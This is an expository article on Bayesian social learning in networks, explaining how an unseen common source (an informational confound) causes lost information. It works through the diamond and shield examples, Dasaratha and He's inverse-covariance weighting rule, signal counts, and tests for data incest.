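# Informational confounds in Bayesian social learning on networks: how unseen common sources slow the pooling of private information

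## Learning in turn from people one can see

Social learning means forming beliefs by watching what other people do or hearing what they think. Economists have modelled it since the early 1990s, mostly with people who act one after another, each drawing on the choices of some of those who went before. An informational confound arises when several of the people a learner watches have themselves learned from somebody she cannot see. Their opinions then overlap by an amount she cannot determine, so some of what they found out for themselves never reaches her. This happens even if everybody reasons flawlessly. Dasaratha and He give the fullest treatment in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (first version November 2019, since revised).

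### The model

Everyone wants to know the same fact, which economists call the state. It is either 1 or 0 (a restaurant is good or bad, say), and the two values are equally likely at the outset. People act once each, in a fixed order.

When her turn comes, a person sees a private signal, which is a noisy piece of evidence that nobody else sees, and the actions of her neighbours, the earlier people she can watch. In Dasaratha and He's version, the signal is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 if the state is 1 and −1 if the state is 0, and with the same variance σ² for everybody. Given the state, people's signals are independent. A person's neighbours may be all of her predecessors, a few of them or none. The network is the full pattern of who watches whom, and everybody knows it.

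She then names a number *a* between 0 and 1, and her penalty is the square of the distance between *a* and the state. If she thinks the state is 1 with probability *p*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *a*)² + (1 − *p*)*a*², which is smallest at *a* = *p*. Her best action is therefore her belief, and anyone who sees the action knows the belief exactly. An action that reveals the belief in this way is called rich. The squared penalty is a convenience, since Dasaratha and He get the same results from any decision in which different beliefs always lead to different best choices. Choosing whether to buy a product is a coarse action, because someone 55 percent sure that the product is good and someone 99 percent sure may both buy it, and an onlooker cannot tell them apart.

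People in this model care only about their own accuracy, so nobody distorts her action to inform those who come later. Rational people can therefore follow only one sequence of decision rules. Person 1 has only her signal, so she has one best rule. Person 2 knows that rule, so she also has one best rule, and the same reasoning applies to everyone after her.

The assumption that everybody knows the whole network is plainly unrealistic for any group larger than a small office. But it is useful because it favors the learner, so any failure to learn here occurs even though she knows exactly who watched whom.

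### Log-odds, and the chain that loses nothing

Independent evidence is easier to combine using odds than probabilities. The odds on state 1 are its probability divided by the probability of state 0. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probability if the state is 1 to its probability if the state is 0. Two independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds by both ratios. Suppose two people start from even odds and, on independent evidence, one becomes 73 percent sure of state 1 and the other 88 percent sure. Their odds are about 2.7 and 7.4, so the combined evidence gives odds of about 20, or a probability of 95 percent.

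Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds from independent pieces of evidence add. The log-odds are 0 when the two states are equally likely, positive when state 1 is more likely and negative when state 0 is. For Gaussian signals, the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at *s* is e raised to the power 2*s*/σ², so a signal of *s* adds 2*s*/σ² to the log-odds. With a variance of 1, this is twice the signal.

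In slides for a talk on the same paper, Dasaratha and He (2020) use four people with signals of 0.5, 1.0, −0.2 and 0.8. The table below puts those four people in single file, each seeing only the person directly ahead. (The variance is 1.)

| Person | Signal | Signal in log-odds | Belief from own signal alone | Running total of log-odds | Belief in the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
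| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 4.2 | 0.99 |

Person 2 sees an action of 0.73, converts it to log-odds of 1.0, adds the 2.0 from her own signal and announces 0.95. Person 3 sees 0.95, converts it to 3.0 and adds −0.4 from her own signal. She can't tell whether the 3.0 came from 1.0 and 2.0 or from 4.0 and −1.0, but she needs only the total. In the same way, the hundredth person learns the combined evidence of the first ninety-nine by seeing the ninety-ninth person's action. The signals need not be normally distributed, because log-odds from independent evidence add whatever the distribution.

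Dasaratha and He show that a network loses no information if and only if everyone sees their immediate predecessor. The chain argument proves the "if" direction. For the "only if" direction, suppose that person 10 cannot see person 9. Nobody acted between them, so no one else's action can carry person 9's signal to person 10, who therefore lacks at least one signal. When the immediate predecessor is visible, extra links to people further back change nothing, because the predecessor's action already contains what those people knew.

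### Two friends and a critic

Problems arise when people do not learn in single file. Suppose two friends recommend a restaurant to a newcomer in town. One is 95 percent sure that it is good and the other 65 percent, which in log-odds is 3.0 and 0.6. How confident the newcomer should be depends on where the friends got their opinions.

If each friend ate there on a separate evening and neither has heard anyone else's view, their opinions have no common source and are independent. She then adds them to get log-odds of 3.6, or 97 percent.

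Or perhaps both friends read the same newspaper critic before forming a view, and the newcomer has read him too. If the critic was 73 percent sure, or 1.0 in log-odds, each friend rightly included that 1.0 in their recommendation. Adding the two recommendations therefore counts it twice, an error economists call double counting. The newcomer can correct it by subtracting the critic's 1.0 once, which leaves 2.6, or 93 percent. Putting a negative weight on the critic's opinion in this way is called anti-imitation. It removes the duplicate and doesn't imply any distrust of the critic.

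In the remaining case, both friends read the critic and the newcomer did not. She knows that the right total is 3.6 minus whatever the critic thought, but she does not know what he thought. If he was undecided, the total is 3.6 and she should be 97 percent sure. If he was at 1.0, she should be 93 percent sure. If he was at 3.0, the more enthusiastic friend learned nothing of her own and the other had a bad meal (worth −2.4), so she should be only 65 percent sure. The friends' two recommendations are the same for all three of these opinions.

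Like the newcomer, person 3 in the chain could not separate the signals in what she saw. But she needed only their total, and the total she saw counted each signal once. The newcomer sees a sum that counts one signal twice and the others once, and she cannot correct it without knowing the value of the repeated signal.

From two warm recommendations, she can infer that the critic was probably warm as well, and her best policy is to give each friend somewhat less than full weight. This discount reduces the influence of the critic's duplicated opinion, but also of what each friend discovered alone. The more she discounts to avoid overcounting the critic, the more of her friends' own information she loses. This trade-off causes the loss, and the unseen critic is the informational confound.

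The newcomer and her friends all reason correctly. She knows that the critic exists, that both friends read him, and how much weight they gave him. The only thing she doesn't know is the critic's number. Her friends were each right to use a good source. A naive learner, who takes both recommendations at face value and adds them, would do worse than the newcomer. But that is a separate error with separate consequences, and correcting it would still leave the learner without the critic's number.

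*Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2013) includes an example that shows why the missing number matters. A tourist sees locals queueing outside Café M and forms a good opinion of it. She then finds that the local newspaper, which she believes the locals read, has given the café its maximum three stars. If the review is better than she would have guessed from the queue, she should now think *less* of the café than she did before reading it, because the queue owed more to the newspaper, and less to what the locals knew for themselves, than she had supposed. Likewise, in the arithmetic above, 3.6 minus the critic's number falls as that number rises.

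### Where the question came from

The sequential model began with two papers on a different failure. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee 1992), 100 people arrive one at a time to choose between neighbouring restaurants A and B. The prior odds slightly favour A, 51 to 49. Ninety-nine people have signals favouring B. The other person has a signal favouring A, happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person's signal for B cancels the signal she infers from the first person's choice, so she falls back on the prior and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her signal had been, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 end up in A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

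Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, reached the same idea independently. In their simplest case, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a signal that is right with some probability above one half, and anyone who is undecided tosses a coin. Once the first two people have adopted, the third adopts even if her own signal is bad, and so does everyone after her. With signals that are right 70 percent of the time, their formula implies that about one in four such sequences settles permanently on the wrong choice.

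*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), defines a herd as an outcome in which everyone acts alike from some point on, and a cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on her private signal. Banerjee's "herd behavior" is a cascade by this definition. If people could see each other's signals, they would also end up in a herd, but a correct one, because evidence would accumulate until the truth was clear. The harm in the 1992 models comes from the cascade, which stops new evidence from becoming public.

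Coarse actions make this herding possible. If Banerjee's diners had announced their exact beliefs instead of just choosing one of two restaurants, the second diner would have announced 51 percent for A, noticeably less than the first, and the third would have seen that the second diner's signal favoured B. The ninety-odd further signals for B would then easily have persuaded later diners to choose B.

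Eyster and Rabin kept rich actions and studied redundancy in what people observe. In one of their examples, doctors see which medicines their predecessors prescribed but not how the patients fared. A good medicine cures one patient in five and a bad one cures one in ten. For one plausible range of caseloads, a rational doctor who has watched a first doctor and 31 followers all stick with a medicine should still abandon it if her own first six patients fail to recover, because the 31 were mostly copying and their choices are very weak evidence that it works. Eyster and Rabin also found that the single file is one of very few arrangements in which rational people never need to anti-imitate anyone. But they restricted their formal analysis to settings where the learner can recover everything relevant from what she sees, and set aside the case of the unseen source as a complication.

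Research on learning in networks has mostly focused on whether people eventually learn the truth, an emphasis that Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, still describe as central. In a 2016 survey of learning in social networks, Benjamin Golub and Evan Sadler called the speed of learning in these models "a significant gap in our knowledge" and attributed this to the complexity of Bayesian updating on a network. Since then, Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, have studied people who act repeatedly and proved that a constant that depends only on the quality of private signals limits the speed of learning, whatever the size or shape of the network. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) likewise finds that almost all private information is wasted as a group of such people grows, and traces this to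 the tension between choosing the best action for oneself and choosing one that informs others.

Dasaratha and He attribute Huang and colleagues' bound to coarse actions, as in the herding models. In their own model, people see their neighbours' beliefs directly, which removes that source of loss. The model also uses Gaussian signals, which avoid the complexity that Golub and Sadler complained about. Because sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, each person's best rule on any network is to add her own log-odds to a fixed weighted sum of her neighbours' log-odds. The weights depend only on who sees whom, and one can compute them exactly.

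## The smallest cases, worked out exactly

The newcomer, who has never read the critic both her friends follow, knows she should give each friend less than full weight. With Gaussian signals, we can calculate exactly how much less, and how much information she still loses, using a network of only four people. Person 1 (the critic) acts on her own signal. Persons 2 and 3 (the friends) each have a signal and see person 1, but not each other. Person 4 (the newcomer) has a signal and sees persons 2 and 3.

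The network is a shield if person 4 also sees person 1, and a diamond if she doesn't. Both names come from Eyster and Rabin, who count a shield as a special kind of diamond. Dasaratha and He use "diamond" only when person 4 cannot see person 1, and the word has that narrower meaning below.

### The shield

Let *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ be the four signals in log-odds, and let *l*₁, *l*₂, *l*₃ and *l*₄ be the four people's final log-odds. Person 1 has only her own signal, so *l*₁ = *x*₁. Persons 2 and 3 each add their own signal to person 1's, so *l*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *l*₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₃.

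Like the newcomer who had read the critic, person 4 in the shield adds up her friends and subtracts the critic once:

*l*₄ = *x*₄ + *l*₂ + *l*₃ − *l*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄.

She has all four signals, each counted once. For example, the signals in the single-file table are 1.0, 2.0, −0.4 and 1.6 in log-odds. With these signals, persons 1, 2 and 3 announce 73, 95 and 65 percent, or 1.0, 3.0 and 0.6 in log-odds. Person 4 computes 1.6 + 3.0 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 4.2, or 98.5 percent, the same belief as the fourth person in the single file.

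The subtraction is exact, so it works for any signal distribution, but its conclusions can look odd. In an example from Eyster and Rabin, an early person is 5/6 sure of state 1 (odds of 5), and two later people who have each seen her are only 2/3 sure (odds of 2). A fourth person who sees all three and has no evidence of her own should multiply the two later odds and divide by the early one, which gives odds of 4/5, or a 44 percent chance of state 1. She is right to think state 1 less likely than not, even though everyone she sees thinks the opposite, because the two later people each started from odds of 5 and came down to 2, so each must have found fairly strong evidence against it.

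### The diamond

In the diamond, person 4 can't see *l*₁. Suppose that she puts a weight *b* on each friend. Her friends then contribute

*b*(*l*₂ + *l*₃) = 2*b*·*x*₁ + *b*·*x*₂ + *b*·*x*₃

to her log-odds. She is free to choose *b*, but whatever she chooses, the critic's signal gets twice the weight of either friend's. With *b* = 1 she counts the friends' signals correctly and the critic's twice. With *b* = 1/2 she counts the critic's correctly and the friends' at half strength.

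If the state is 1, the log-odds from one signal have mean 2/σ² and variance 4/σ². To find the best *b*, it helps to use these quantities as units, so that one signal has mean 1 and variance 1, and a sum of *n* independent signals has mean *n* and variance *n*. A signal with weight *w* contributes *w* to the mean and *w*² to the variance. The friends' contribution therefore has mean 2*b* + *b* + *b* = 4*b* and variance 4*b*² + *b*² + *b*² = 6*b*².

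In these units, a correct belief must have a mean equal to its variance. Suppose that an onlooker with no evidence of her own learns that a rational person has log-odds of 3. She should adopt log-odds of 3 too, because the other person has already weighed her evidence properly. A belief that an onlooker can adopt unchanged is calibrated. The belief itself can be treated as a signal. If it is Gaussian with mean *m* in state 1, mean −*m* in state 0 and variance *v* in both, then seeing a value *l* should move the onlooker's log-odds by 2*ml*/*v*, by the same calculation that gave 2*s*/σ² for a private signal. This equals *l* only if *v* = 2*m*. A single signal, with mean 2/σ² and variance 4/σ², satisfies this condition, and measuring in signals removes the factor of two. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood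 Aitchison simplex*, prove that the variance must be twice the mean, and say that statisticians have known this at least since the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

Setting 4*b* = 6*b*² gives *b* = 2/3. The friends' contribution then has a mean and variance of 8/3, so it is worth 8/3 signals. With her own signal, person 4 has the equivalent of 11/3 signals, or about 3.67, out of the four that exist.

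(The calculation assumed that she weights both friends equally. If she used weights *b* and *c* instead, the mean would be 2(*b* + *c*) and the variance would be (*b* + *c*)² + *b*² + *c*². For a given total weight the mean is fixed, and the variance is smallest when *b* = *c*.)

With the same four signals as before, person 4 computes 1.6 + (2/3)(3.0 + 0.6) = 4.0, or 98.2 percent, slightly less than the 98.5 percent she would reach in the shield. The final weights are 4/3 on the critic's signal, 2/3 on each friend's and 1 on her own, so she gives the critic's signal a third too much weight and each friend's a third too little.

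This also determines what the newcomer in the restaurant example should think if she has no experience of her own. Her friends' log-odds were 3.0 and 0.6, which sum to 3.6. If the critic and each friend had equally good evidence, her best log-odds are two thirds of that sum, 2.4, or a probability of 92 percent. This is the same as subtracting 1.2 from the sum in place of the critic's unknown log-odds.

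The next table compares three weights that person 4 might use. The last column is the squared mean divided by the variance. This ratio is *n* for a sum of *n* independent signals, so the column gives the number of independent signals that would point to the true state as often as person 4 would with that weight.

| Weight on each friend | Weight on critic's signal | Weight on each friend's signal | Mean | Variance | Equivalent signals |
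| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 3.60 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 3.57 |

In this network, using the wrong weight only slightly reduces her chance of leaning the right way. But none of the weights gets her to 4, because none changes the two-to-one ratio. The more serious problem with a weight of 1 is overconfidence. Someone who adds everything up ends with log-odds whose variance is well above their mean, and an onlooker should multiply them by 5/7 before using them.

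A plain average (the first row of the table) counts the shared signal exactly once, but it is not optimal. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, explains why with a different example. Three interns make independent forecasts. Two experts each combine a different intern's forecast with the third intern's, which both experts have, and a decision-maker hears only from the experts. Any average whose weights sum to one gives the shared forecast the right weight but gives the private ones too little. The decision-maker does better with weights that sum to more than one, because the gain from using more of the private information outweighs the harm from overcounting the shared part. If the three interns are equally informative, Satopää's formula gives each expert a weight of 2/3.

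This seems to conflict with a common complaint about averages, made for instance in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, that they overemphasise what the judges share at the expense of what each knows privately. Both claims are true of the first row of the table. The plain average gives the critic's signal a weight of exactly 1, but that is twice the weight of each friend's signal, which is too much relative to the friends' signals.

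### How much depends on the Gaussian assumption

Stolarczyk, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2016), in *Loss of information in feedforward social networks*, find the same loss in a model where the unknown fact is a number, such as a length, instead of one of two states. Three people measure the number with equally large errors. One intermediary averages measurements 1 and 2, another averages measurements 2 and 3, and a final person, who has no measurement, hears from the two intermediaries. Her best estimate puts weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on the three measurements, and the variance of its error is 3/8 of a single measurement's. Equal weights would give 1/3. The average of *n* measurements has 1/*n* of the variance of one, so 3/8 corresponds to 8/3 measurements, the same value as for the friends in the diamond. Stolarczyk and colleagues also point out that if the person who makes measurement 2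 has a bias that nobody else knows about, half of that bias ends up in the final estimate.

The 2/3 depends on the signals being Gaussian. Person 4 needs only arithmetic in the shield, but in the diamond she has to guess which signals lay behind what she sees, and Eyster and Rabin note that this requires knowing how likely different signals are. Suppose signals can take only two values, +1 and −1 in log-odds. If one friend is at 2, that friend's signal and the critic's must both have been +1, and person 4 can then work out the other friend's signal. The signals are ambiguous only when both friends are at 0, since the critic's could have been +1 and both friends' −1, or the reverse. Log-odds of 1 mean that a signal is right about 73 percent of the time, so this happens in about one case in five. Person 4 therefore usually loses nothing with two-valued signals but occasionally loses everything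 the friends knew, whereas with Gaussian signals she loses a little every time.

Gaussian signals are a simplification, but probably not a very misleading one if each person's evidence comes from several observations. Dasaratha and He simulated a network with two people at each stage, each of whom saw both people from the stage before. They gave each person either one coarse signal or many weaker ones with the same total strength. By the fourth stage, the average log-odds were 1.315 with one coarse signal each, 1.207 with a hundred weak ones, and 1.232 with a single Gaussian signal.

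### The rule for any network

The diamond calculation works for any number of people and any pattern of links. In Proposition 1, Dasaratha and He prove the weighted-sum rule mentioned earlier and give a formula for the weights.

The proof goes down the line from person 1, whose log-odds are simply those of her signal. Suppose that everybody before person *i* holds log-odds that are a weighted sum of signals. Then the log-odds that person *i* sees are jointly Gaussian, with the same variances and covariances in both states and with means that have opposite signs in the two states. By Bayes' rule, person *i* needs the logarithm of the ratio of the probability density of what she sees in state 1 to its density in state 0. The quadratic terms in the two log densities are identical and cancel, which leaves a linear function of what she sees. Person *i*'s log-odds are therefore also a weighted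 sum of signals, and the same argument applies to person *i* + 1.

The formula for the weights is

weights = 2 × (neighbours' means in state 1) × (inverse of the neighbours' covariance matrix).

The covariance matrix has each neighbour's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neighbours elsewhere. Multiplying by its inverse means solving a set of simultaneous equations, one for each neighbour. Measured in signals, these equations lose the factor of 2. The left side of a neighbour's equation is her variance times her own weight, plus her covariance with each of the other neighbours times that neighbour's weight. The right side is her mean.

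In the diamond, each friend has two signals, so each has mean 2 and variance 2. They have one signal in common, so their covariance is 1. The equations are

2*b*₂ + *b*₃ = 2
*b*₂ + 2*b*₃ = 2

and the solution is 2/3 for both. In the shield, person 1 is also a neighbour, with mean 1, variance 1 and a covariance of 1 with each friend, and there are three equations:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ = 1
*b*₁ + 2*b*₂ + *b*₃ = 2
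*b*₁ + *b*₂ + 2*b*₃ = 2

Subtracting the top equation from each of the others gives *b*₂ = 1 and *b*₃ = 1, so *b*₁ = −1. The negative weight on the critic comes out of the same rule as the discount on the friends. (How general this kind of anti-imitation is depends on the pattern of links.)

Neither set of equations contains σ². If everyone's signals become noisier, the means and covariances shrink in the same proportion and the weights stay the same. A newcomer whose friends and critic are all equally poor judges of restaurants should still use 2/3, though she will end up less sure.

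### One number for accuracy

A rational person's log-odds are always Gaussian and calibrated, so their variance is always twice their mean, or equal to it when measured in signals. A single number therefore describes the whole distribution. This number is the signal count, *r*ᵢ, the number of independent private signals that would make someone exactly as accurate as person *i*. Dasaratha and He call it the number of signals that social learning aggregates by person *i*, and their Proposition 2 states that every rational person in every network has one. Like the weights, *r*ᵢ does not depend on σ².

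A person's log-odds are a weighted sum of everybody's signals, and her signal count is both the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares. Person 4 in the diamond has weights of 4/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1, which add up to 11/3, as do their squares. Someone in her position who adds both friends' log-odds to her own at full weight has weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1. These add up to 5, but their squares add up to 7. No number of independent signals would produce beliefs like hers, so she has no signal count.

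A signal count can be fractional, such as 11/3, and still correspond to a definite level of accuracy. In state 1, the log-odds of a person with signal count *r* have a mean of 2*r*/σ² and a standard deviation of 2√*r*/σ, so she leans towards the truth with the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below √*r*/σ. If σ is 3, this probability is 63 percent for one signal, 74 percent for 11/3 signals, and 75 percent for four.

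The signal count also ranks people for any decision they might face. Sources of information usually can't be ranked this way. For example, one medical test might never miss a disease but give many false alarms, while another gives no false alarms but misses many cases. Which is more useful depends on how bad it is to treat a healthy person and how bad it is to leave a sick one untreated. The stakes don't affect the ranking by signal count. Suppose Ann has a count of 4 and Bea has a count of 3. If Ann multiplied her log-odds by 3/4 and added random noise with a variance of 3/4, measured in signals, the result would have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3, so it would behave exactly like Bea's log-odds in both states. By using that number to decide as Bea would, Ann would do as well as Bea on average, whatever the stakes. Ann can also decide without adding the noise, so she never does worse than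 Bea on average and usually does better. Statisticians call this relation the Blackwell ordering.

### Many neighbours, one unseen source

Losing a third of a signal out of four is a small loss, but the loss becomes much larger when there are more friends. Dasaratha and He extend the diamond to three groups. The first group has *K*₁ people, who have only their own signals. The second has *K*₂ people, each of whom sees everyone in the first group. The third is one person who sees everyone in the second group but nobody in the first.

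Each of the *K*₂ neighbours has 1 + *K*₁ signals, of which she shares *K*₁ with every other neighbour. All the neighbours are in the same position, so the final person uses the same weight *b* for each, and the simultaneous equations reduce to one. The variance of a neighbour is 1 + *K*₁, and she has a covariance of *K*₁ with each of the *K*₂ − 1 others, so

*b*[(1 + *K*₁) + (*K*₂ − 1)*K*₁] = 1 + *K*₁.

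The bracket simplifies to 1 + *K*₁*K*₂, so the weight is *b* = (1 + *K*₁)/(1 + *K*₁*K*₂). Each neighbour has a mean of 1 + *K*₁, and the final person adds a signal of her own, so her signal count is

1 + *K*₂(1 + *K*₁)²/(1 + *K*₁*K*₂).

With one source and two neighbours, this is the diamond again, with a weight of 2/3 and a count of 11/3. The table below keeps one unseen source and increases the number of neighbours. The last column gives the count she would have if her neighbours had acted only on their own signals.

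| Neighbours | Signals that exist, source included | Weight on each neighbour | Signal count with one unseen source | Signal count with no common source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.18 | 4.64 | 11 |
| 100 | 102 | 0.02 | 4.96 | 101 |

With two neighbours, the final person is better off if both have seen the source, even though she can't see it herself, because the information she gains from it through them outweighs what she loses to the overlap in what they know. With three neighbours, the gain and the loss are equal. With four or more, she is better off if none of them has seen it. With a hundred neighbours who have seen it, she has under five signals' worth of information instead of 101, and adding more neighbours would never bring the total to five.

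Suppose again that σ is 3, so that one signal points the right way 63 percent of the time. Each neighbour has also seen the source, so she has two signals and leans the right way 68 percent of the time. The final person, who sees a hundred such neighbours and has her own signal, leans the right way 77 percent of the time. If the neighbours had never seen the source, each would lean the right way only 63 percent of the time, but the final person would do so more than 99.9 percent of the time.

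Extra neighbours stop helping because averaging their log-odds does not remove the noise in the source's signal. Each neighbour's log-odds combine the source's signal with her own, so the average is the source's signal plus the average of the neighbours' own signals. As the number of neighbours grows, this second part approaches its mean, which is 2/σ² in state 1 and −2/σ² in state 0. The final person would know the state for certain if she could isolate this part, but she sees only the sum, which still has all the noise of the source's signal. Even with infinitely many neighbours, she would learn only the source's signal shifted up by 2/σ² in state 1 or down by the same amount in state 0.

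The limit is 5 because a crowd of any size is worth at most four signals, and the observer's own signal is the fifth. The source's signal alone has mean 1 and variance 1. The shift raises the mean to 2 and leaves the variance at 1. The shifted signal's worth, measured in signals, is its squared mean divided by its variance, which is 4.

Statisticians studying how to pool expert opinions found the same kind of ceiling much earlier. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with correlated errors are only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, and derived upper bounds on their value. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, uses the same inverse-covariance rule as Dasaratha and He. In his model, *N* equally good experts whose log-odds have pairwise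 correlation ρ are worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) times as much as one expert, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With one unseen source, any two neighbours share one of their two signals, so ρ is 1/2 and the crowd is worth at most twice as much as one neighbour. Each neighbour has two signals, so the limit is again four signals.

Kahn also simulated ten experts to test the effect of ignoring correlation. When the experts were independent, adding up their log-odds scored as well as his rule. When they were correlated, the scores from simple addition fell steeply as the correlation rose and as he included more experts. So extra neighbours help a rational learner only slightly and can make a naive one worse off.

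A better-informed source makes the neighbours more accurate but leaves the final person with little to add. Her count exceeds theirs by

1 + (*K*₂ − 1)(1 + *K*₁)/(1 + *K*₁*K*₂),

which is always less than 3 if there is at least one source, and one of those signals is her own. This margin grows with the number of neighbours and shrinks with the number of sources. With ten sources and a hundred neighbours, for example, the neighbours have 11 signals each and the final person has 13.1, although the group as a whole has 111. When one such group follows another, a small gain of this kind is all that each of them can add.

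Dasaratha and He note that a single person with a more precise signal could stand in for the whole first group. The same algebra holds if that person's signal is weaker than everyone else's, so *K*₁ can also be a fraction. With a hundred neighbours, a source that has only a tenth of a signal's worth of information reduces the final person's count from 101 to 12. The worst source for a hundred neighbours has nearly one signal's worth, about as much as each neighbour learns alone. A much weaker source adds less noise to the neighbours' average, while a much stronger one passes on more information of its own.

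## Which patterns of links cause the loss

The shield and the diamond differ by one link, which lets person 4 see person 1. In a network of hundreds of people, similar patterns can occur anywhere, and the common source may be many steps away from the people she influenced. Several papers give conditions for finding these patterns, but some of the conditions also flag networks where there is no loss.

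### Two friends who have not learned from each other

Eyster and Rabin describe the general form of the shield, the pattern that forces anti-imitation, in terms of four people, *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. Persons *j* and *k* have both learned from *i*, either directly or through other people, neither has learned from the other, and *l* sees all three directly. They prove that if everyone in a network can extract all the useful information behind what she sees, somebody anti-imitates somebody else if and only if the network contains a shield.

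The loss depends on each part of the pattern. If only *j* had learned from *i*, there would be no duplicate to subtract. If *k* had seen *j*, *k*'s belief would already include everything *j* knew, so *l* could follow *k* and ignore the other two.

Shields arise in ordinary circumstances. Suppose three people act at each stage and each sees everyone from earlier stages. Each person at stage 2 adds the three stage-1 signals to her own. Someone at stage 3 who adds up the three stage-2 beliefs counts every stage-1 signal three times, so she must subtract each stage-1 person's log-odds twice. If all six people say 60 percent, or 0.405 in log-odds, her total is 3 × 0.405 − 6 × 0.405 = −1.2, a probability of about 23 percent (Eyster and Rabin round it to 25). She should doubt what all six believe, because each stage-2 person saw three opinions of 60 percent, which together justify 77 percent, and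 had a signal of her own that lowered her belief to 60.

A reporting delay has a similar effect. In another of Eyster and Rabin's examples, people act one at a time and see everyone before them except the most recent person, as when a trader can't yet see a trade placed a moment before her own. Person 6 then adds the log-odds of persons 3 and 4 and subtracts those of person 1, whom both saw. Later in the sequence, people ignore about a third of their predecessors, imitate a third and anti-imitate a third.

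The published version of Eyster and Rabin's article also limits the sum of the weights. In any set of interconnected people, a rational person imitates at most one person on net, so the weights add up to at most 1. In the shield, the weights are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. The rule can fail when a source is unseen, as in the diamond, where the two weights of 2/3 add up to 4/3.

### When the source is out of sight

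If *l* can no longer see *i*, the shield becomes a diamond and *i* becomes a confound. Under Dasaratha and He's broader definition, a network causes information confounding if several paths (chains of links along which information can travel) lead from an earlier person to a later one who does not see the earlier person directly.

Engineers who study double counting in sensor networks and review sites call it "data incest", and they also trace it to multiple paths. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, describe a diner who rates a restaurant as excellent. A second diner reads her rating, eats there and also rates it highly. The first diner returns to the site, takes the second rating as confirmation and posts another good one. She has now counted her original opinion twice, once from memory and once through the second diner. She could correct for this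 because she knows what she wrote, so her own rating is a common source but not a confound.

Dasaratha and He's definition covers every confound, but it also covers harmless cases. Suppose person 2 sees person 1, person 3 sees persons 1 and 2, and person 4 sees persons 2 and 3. This satisfies the definition because person 1's signal can reach person 4 through either person 2 or person 3, and person 4 does not see person 1. Yet person 4 loses nothing. Person 3 saw person 2, so person 3's belief already combines the first three signals, and person 4 can add her own signal to it and ignore person 2.

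Eyster and Rabin's pattern excludes this case because it requires that *j* and *k* have not learned from each other. They prove that if every diamond in a network is also a shield, meaning that the person at the bottom sees the one at the top, each person recovers all the signals that have reached her.

The proof gives a procedure for doing so. Person *l* first adds up the log-odds of the neighbours from whom no other neighbour has learned. This total contains every signal that has reached her, some more than once. She then finds the latest person whose signal appears more than once. That person must have influenced two of *l*'s neighbours who have not learned from each other, and so is at the top of a diamond and, by assumption, visible to *l*. Person *l* subtracts that person's log-odds until only one copy of the signal remains. This changes only that signal and earlier ones, so *l* can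 then correct the next miscounted signal, working backwards, in the same way.

But some networks lose nothing even though they contain a diamond that isn't a shield. Suppose person 2 sees person 1, persons 3 and 4 each see only person 2, and person 5 sees persons 2, 3 and 4. Persons 1, 3, 4 and 5 form a diamond, and person 5 cannot see person 1. She doesn't need to, because person 2's belief contains exactly the information that persons 3 and 4 share. By subtracting that belief once, she removes the duplicates of person 1's and person 2's signals.

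### An exact test

Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, give a condition that determines whether information is lost in all these cases. They consider a review site whose administrator knows the whole network and wants to pass on beliefs without double counting. For each person, the administrator works out the weights on earlier people's log-odds that would count every signal that has reached that person exactly once. The person loses no information if all the nonzero weights fall on people they can see. Otherwise, no other choice of weights can prevent the loss.

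No other weights will work because only one set of weights gives the right count. The latest predecessor's signal appears in nobody else's log-odds, so her weight has to be 1 if her signal has reached the person and 0 if it hasn't. Once that weight is fixed, the need to count the next latest predecessor's signal once determines her weight, and so on back to person 1. (The test takes people in order, and assumes that everyone earlier has passed it.)

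The table applies the test to the last person in four networks. In each network, several paths lead to her from someone she cannot see.

| Who sees whom | Person out of sight | Weights needed on persons 1, 2, 3 (and 4) | Last person's signal count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 3 see 1; 4 sees 2 and 3 (the diamond) | 1 | −1, 1, 1 | 11/3 out of 4 |
| 2 sees 1; 3 sees 1 and 2; 4 sees 2 and 3 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 4 out of 4 |
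| 2 sees 1; 3 and 4 see 2; 5 sees 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 0, −1, 1, 1 | 5 out of 5 |
| 3 and 4 see 1 and 2; 5 sees 1, 3 and 4 | 2 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 14/3 out of 5 |
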